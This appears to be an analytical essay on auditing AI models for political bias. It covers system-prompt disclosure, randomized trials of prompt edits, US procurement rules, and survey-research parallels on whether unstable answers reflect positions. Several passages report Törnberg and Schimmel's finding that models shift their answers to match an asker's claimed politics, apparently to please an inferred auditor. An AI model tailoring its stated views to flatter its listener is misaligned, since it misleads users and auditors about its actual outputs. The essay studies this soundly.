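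If a company publishes its prompt with a complete version history, outsiders can replay an edit, as the New York Times did with Grok. xAI's history was incomplete in July 2025. Auditors can partly check a published prompt with Levin and colleagues' test, which was designed for this purpose. They send the same questions to the product and to the bare model with the published prompt, then compare the answers. A close match would be reassuring, but a mismatch could also come from search, memory or a different model. Publishing the prompt also can't reveal a lean that a company trains into the model, and Lasser considers such training much more opaque than a system prompt.

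A replay also requires the old model, which the provider may have withdrawn, as xAI did with Grok 3. Providers could keep withdrawn models available to auditors for a fixed period, such as two years.

The strongest evidence would come from an operator randomly assigning accounts to the old or new prompt when it introduces an edit. Anthropic's trial shows that it is practical to randomly assign hidden instructions in a working product, at least with 50 recruited participants. The main objection is that an operator could ask harmless questions or publish only reassuring results. It could reduce this risk by registering the questions in advance and committing to report every result.

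Outside auditors could also collect the answers themselves. The operator would deposit the list of assigned accounts with a third party, and the auditors would question a panel of volunteers like Princeton's. They would not learn who had which prompt until they had scored the answers. Suppose 160 volunteers are evenly divided between the prompts, each provides one answer, and the standard deviation is about 0.8 points, as the Princeton figures imply. The auditors could then reliably detect a shift of roughly 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. That would be enough to detect a blunt edit, but a subtle one would require more answers or more volunteers.

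### Disclosure in US federal contracts

Government purchasing rules are one way to make operators disclose more. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum dated December 11, 2025, Office of Management and Budget director Russell Vought instructs federal agencies on how to buy language models under President Trump's order against "woke AI" (Vought, 2025). Models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, but agencies don't have to request their system prompts. They must request only the acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, user guides and a way to report bad outputs.

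Agencies may ask for system prompts if they decide they need more information. They may also ask for bias test results and any prompts a reseller has added. The vendor discloses these to the agency but has no duty to publish them. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memorandum expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

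One exception in the memorandum could encourage operators to publish their system prompts. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user". An operator could argue that publishing an instruction meets the accessibility condition, which a hidden instruction clearly doesn't meet.

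The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has had its own clause for AI contracts since October 19, 2026. Contractors must report within seven days any "material change that materially increases" bias in a model's outputs (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time. The GSA dropped most of the earlier drafts' references to "unbiased AI principles" and their ban on embedding partisan judgements. The Pentagon still uses the language of neutrality in guidance to its own buyers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

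The GSA clause addresses changes over time more directly than the memorandum does, and its testing rights could let the government collect a useful series of answers. But the duty to report depends on an edit's effect, so a contractor that does not measure bias before and after an edit may never learn that it has something to report. The contractor also has to judge whether an increase in bias is "material". A duty to report every edit to the system prompt, with its date and exact text, would be easier to enforce and would let the government run the comparison itself.

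## Whether answers that move with wording express a position

A government agency that tests a model for political bias assumes that the model has a political leaning to find. Research on wording seems to undermine this assumption. In its bluntest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To hold a position on an issue is to give the same answer to equivalent questions about it.
2. Language models give different answers to equivalent questions.
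3. Models therefore hold no political positions, and scores of their politics measure nothing.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence that models contradict themselves. They reviewed 12 studies that gave models the Political Compass Test and found that ten used prompts meant to force a choice between its four options. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models they tested never picked an option, and the most compliant model picked one for 75.8% of the statements. In 95% of a sample of the answers that picked no option, the model said that it could not express an opinion.

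They then forced GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to choose an option and varied only the opening question. Across ten phrasings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral to 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". They had switched off random sampling, so chance cannot explain the reversals. Asking for a blog post or a similar text instead of a chosen option reversed the majority answer on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral.

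Röttger and colleagues found that some statements got the same answer however they asked, and that both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten phrasings. They do not conclude that models have no positions. That conclusion fits better with Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), who describe a model trained only to predict text as a role-player that can produce many characters. Röttger and colleagues reply that assistants receive further training, which gives them default behaviour. They place the models somewhere between a stable persona and a collection of possible ones, and recommend limiting any claim about a model's opinions to the setting tested.

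Later studies also found that changing the prompt affects some results but not others. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on Dutch and Norwegian parliamentary motions. Paraphrasing the request changed some votes by smaller models, but the models' overall ideological patterns held under every paraphrase. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting techniques could change some stances, but none changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians.

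### People's answers move too

Many people would have few political positions if holding one required always giving the same answer. Survey respondents answer differently when a question uses "forbid" instead of "not allow", and they often contradict themselves even when the wording stays the same. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) describes a panel study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, and chance alone would have produced 10. Third-interview answers could be predicted as well from the first interview as from the second, which is hard to explain if people were gradually changing their minds.

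Converse suggested that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes. If a share *s* of the public has a fixed opinion, and half of the rest pick the same side twice by chance, the total share on the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If that total is 13 in 20, it implies that only 30% have a fixed opinion. The theory fitted almost perfectly for a question about government and private enterprise in areas such as housing and electric power, but less well for other issues.

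Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviews the objections, including Christopher Achen's argument that the survey questions caused most of the instability. Smith considers the division between real attitudes and random answers too sharp, because many people have weak or confused thoughts on an issue.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) explain why people give unstable answers to survey questions. Most people have reasons for favouring either side of an issue, which Zaller and Feldman call considerations. When asked a question, people average the considerations that come to mind, and recent thoughts are more likely to come to mind. In May, one teacher wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education, but a month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big.

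If 80% of a person's considerations are liberal and each answer depends on one drawn at random, the person will give the liberal answer 80% of the time and the same answer twice in a row 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Converse's 13 in 20 could therefore also come from a public in which everybody leans about 77 to 23 towards one side. In Converse's theory, most people have no opinion on the issue, whereas in Zaller and Feldman's, everyone has a lasting tendency but expresses it inconsistently.

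Zaller and Feldman also gathered some direct evidence by asking people what had come to mind as they answered and repeating the interview a month later. Among people whose remarks all favoured one side, 87% to 96% gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue. Among those whose remarks were evenly divided, 50% to 59% did, but this group was very small. Zaller later acknowledged that the theory overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

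Wording can affect an answer at several stages. Zaller and Feldman cite a four-step account by Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski, in which people decide what the question is about, search their memory for relevant thoughts, combine these into a judgement and fit it to the available options. The choice between "forbid" and "allow", for example, may affect only the last step and leave the judgement unchanged. Models need not work this way, but the distinction between forming a judgement and reporting it is still useful, since a forced choice between four options may change only how a model reports a view.

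A better definition is that someone holds a position if they favour one side across a reasonable range of wordings. People and models can then hold positions to different degrees. Röttger and colleagues accept that wording affects people but consider models much more unstable. They did not give people the same test, but presumably few people would change their view of extramarital sex because an interviewer said "thoughts" instead of "view".

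### Stable relations under shifting percentages

Schuman and Presser proposed that wording may change the overall percentages without changing the relations between answers. For example, a friendlier wording might raise support for a policy by 15 points among both conservatives and moderates, which would change the total but not the gap between the groups. Krosnick and Alwin, in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), tested a version of this idea for different ways of measuring values, after other research had found that rating qualities in children produced different correlations from ranking them.

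The relations do not always hold, as the answers on taxes in Smith's welfare experiment showed. Rasinski found a clearer failure in the 1985 survey. When the question was about "drug rehabilitation", 43.9% of conservatives and 64.0% of moderates said the country was spending too little. When it was about "dealing with drug addiction", the figures were 67.9% and 65.5%. A researcher using only the first wording would have reported a 20-point gap between conservatives and moderates that nearly disappeared with the second.

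Researchers can't compare conservatives with moderates within a single model, but they can check whether it agrees most with the same statements when they are reworded. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased the Political Compass Test by machine-translating it into German and back. For Mistral Large, the average answers to the original and paraphrased statements correlated at 0.91 to 0.96.

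A high correlation does not guarantee a stable score, because shifting all answers equally does not change the correlation. If every answer moved half a step towards "agree", the correlation would be perfect but the compass score could change. Some comparisons in the same paper depended on the wording. With the official questionnaire, GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right on economics in Spanish than in English, but this difference disappeared with the paraphrased version.

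### Whether the questions were equivalent

Different answers contradict each other only if the questions mean the same thing. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measures a model's stance on politicians' social media posts with five direct prompts on alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support. A person could agree with a post about potholes without supporting the politician who wrote it, so a model that answers these prompts differently may be consistent.

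Forcing a model to choose can also create contradictions, because a model that consistently declines to take sides may then answer arbitrarily. Röttger and colleagues' free-text experiment had the same problem, because it also told the models to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing.

All the majority reversals in that experiment went from agreement to disagreement, which suggests the models had become less willing to agree in general. On the social axis, 69.2% of Mistral's changes and 84.6% of GPT-3.5's were towards the libertarian end. Törnberg and Schimmel report in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that 25 of the test's 35 political statements on that axis (71%) lean right. Switching from "agree" to "disagree" on random social statements would therefore look like a libertarian shift about 71% of the time, close to Mistral's result.

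Some answers change even when the format stays the same. Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions and options the same and varied only who the asker claimed to be. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, six models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time when the asker gave no identity. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14% and 43%.

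People also adapt their answers to their audience. In 1986 a New York Times poll found that 37% of black Americans approved of President Reagan. Soon afterwards a Washington Post poll, in which black interviewers introduced the survey as a study of black Americans' attitudes, found 23%. Zaller and Feldman suggest that such interviewers may bring different considerations to mind, so people were not necessarily hiding their views. But the models' answers changed far more than this, and a model that reverses its position for a conservative listener holds that position weakly at best.

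### A thousand people and a thousand runs

If an assistant supports a rent cap in 600 of 1,000 runs and opposes it in 400, it has no firm answer to that wording of the question. All the runs come from one model, and together they estimate a single probability. The closest human equivalent is one person who answers the same question 1,000 times and forgets each answer immediately. A survey of 1,000 people with the same split is different because it contains two groups, and everyone in both may have a firm opinion.

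Correlations between answers do not carry over from people to models either. People who support a rent cap may also tend to support higher taxes, and a survey can detect this because the same person answers both questions. A model normally gets each question in a separate conversation, so its answer to one question in a given run does not help predict its answer to another, even if its politics are entirely coherent.

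A 60–40 split can also hide a wording effect if it combines several phrasings. Suppose model A says "yes" in 60% of runs under each of ten phrasings, while model B always says "yes" to six phrasings and always "no" to the other four. Debevc and colleagues separate these cases with a standard formula:

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance between the prompts' averages

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the total variance is 0.24 for both models. Model A's variance is all within prompts, because it gives the same mix of answers whatever the phrasing, while model B's is all between prompts, because the phrasing determines the answer. Only model B's results support the claim that equivalent questions get different answers.

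Törnberg and Schimmel's results look more like model B's, except that the asker's identity varies instead of the phrasing. They repeated the main conditions four times with random sampling on, and most combinations of model, question and asker produced the same choice every time.

### A default and a range

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a model's politics are a "response profile" across different users, not a fixed point on a scale. The same idea can apply to instructions. A model's default is then how it answers when nobody asks for a particular side, and its range is how far those answers move under a stated set of instructions.

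There is some evidence that AI assistants have a default position. Törnberg and Schimmel also tested three askers with no stated politics: an ordinary American, a student and a retiree. These changed the answers to the 30 most partisan questions by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican asker.

The range of answers varies considerably between models. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, answers under 200,000 personas covered 14% of the political compass for Qwen2.5 7B and 49% for Llama 3.1 70B. A model can have a clear default and still give a wide range of answers. In the Swedish election study, Bruinsma and colleagues report that most models had clear tendencies on neutral requests, but all six complied with 83% to 93% of requests for a text in favour of a proposition.

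The main difficulty is that even a model's default answers depend on context. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to guess which answer an asker wanted, without describing the asker, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The researchers infer that models usually lean left partly to please an imagined left-leaning researcher. But the models may simply have named the answers they would have given anyway. A deployed assistant's default also depends on its system prompt, so a political score describes a particular combination of model and instructions.

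Such scores can be useful even if models have no positions in any deeper sense. An experiment on a system prompt has to show that an edit reliably changes the answers, whether or not the model believes them.

A comparison by Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia suggests that leading models share a default position on some questions. *Grok’s views mirror other top AI models despite “anti-woke” branding* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Rayner gave Grok-4, GPT-5, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Chat ten polarising statements, arranged in five incompatible pairs. The models could argue that a statement was true, argue that it was false or decline to take a position. All five reached the same verdict on nine of the statements, and the exception concerned how quickly life arises on Earth-like planets. Grok affirmed human-caused climate change and called Donald Trump a chronic liar,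 despite being marketed as an alternative to "woke" AI.

The models gave similar answers, but this is only indirect evidence that their defaults are stable. Rayner used one prompt, which told every model to act as an "evidence-focused assistant", so the test could not show whether the answers would change if the prompt were worded differently. That instruction may also have made the models more alike than they are in their own products. Because the statements came in opposing pairs, the test amounted to about five questions, several of them on matters of fact such as the age of the Earth. Models can agree on these and still differ on policy, as Grok 4.3 did on migration and crime in the Swedish study. A stronger test would add policy questions, phrase each one in several ways and repeat them under the system prompts that xAI has published.
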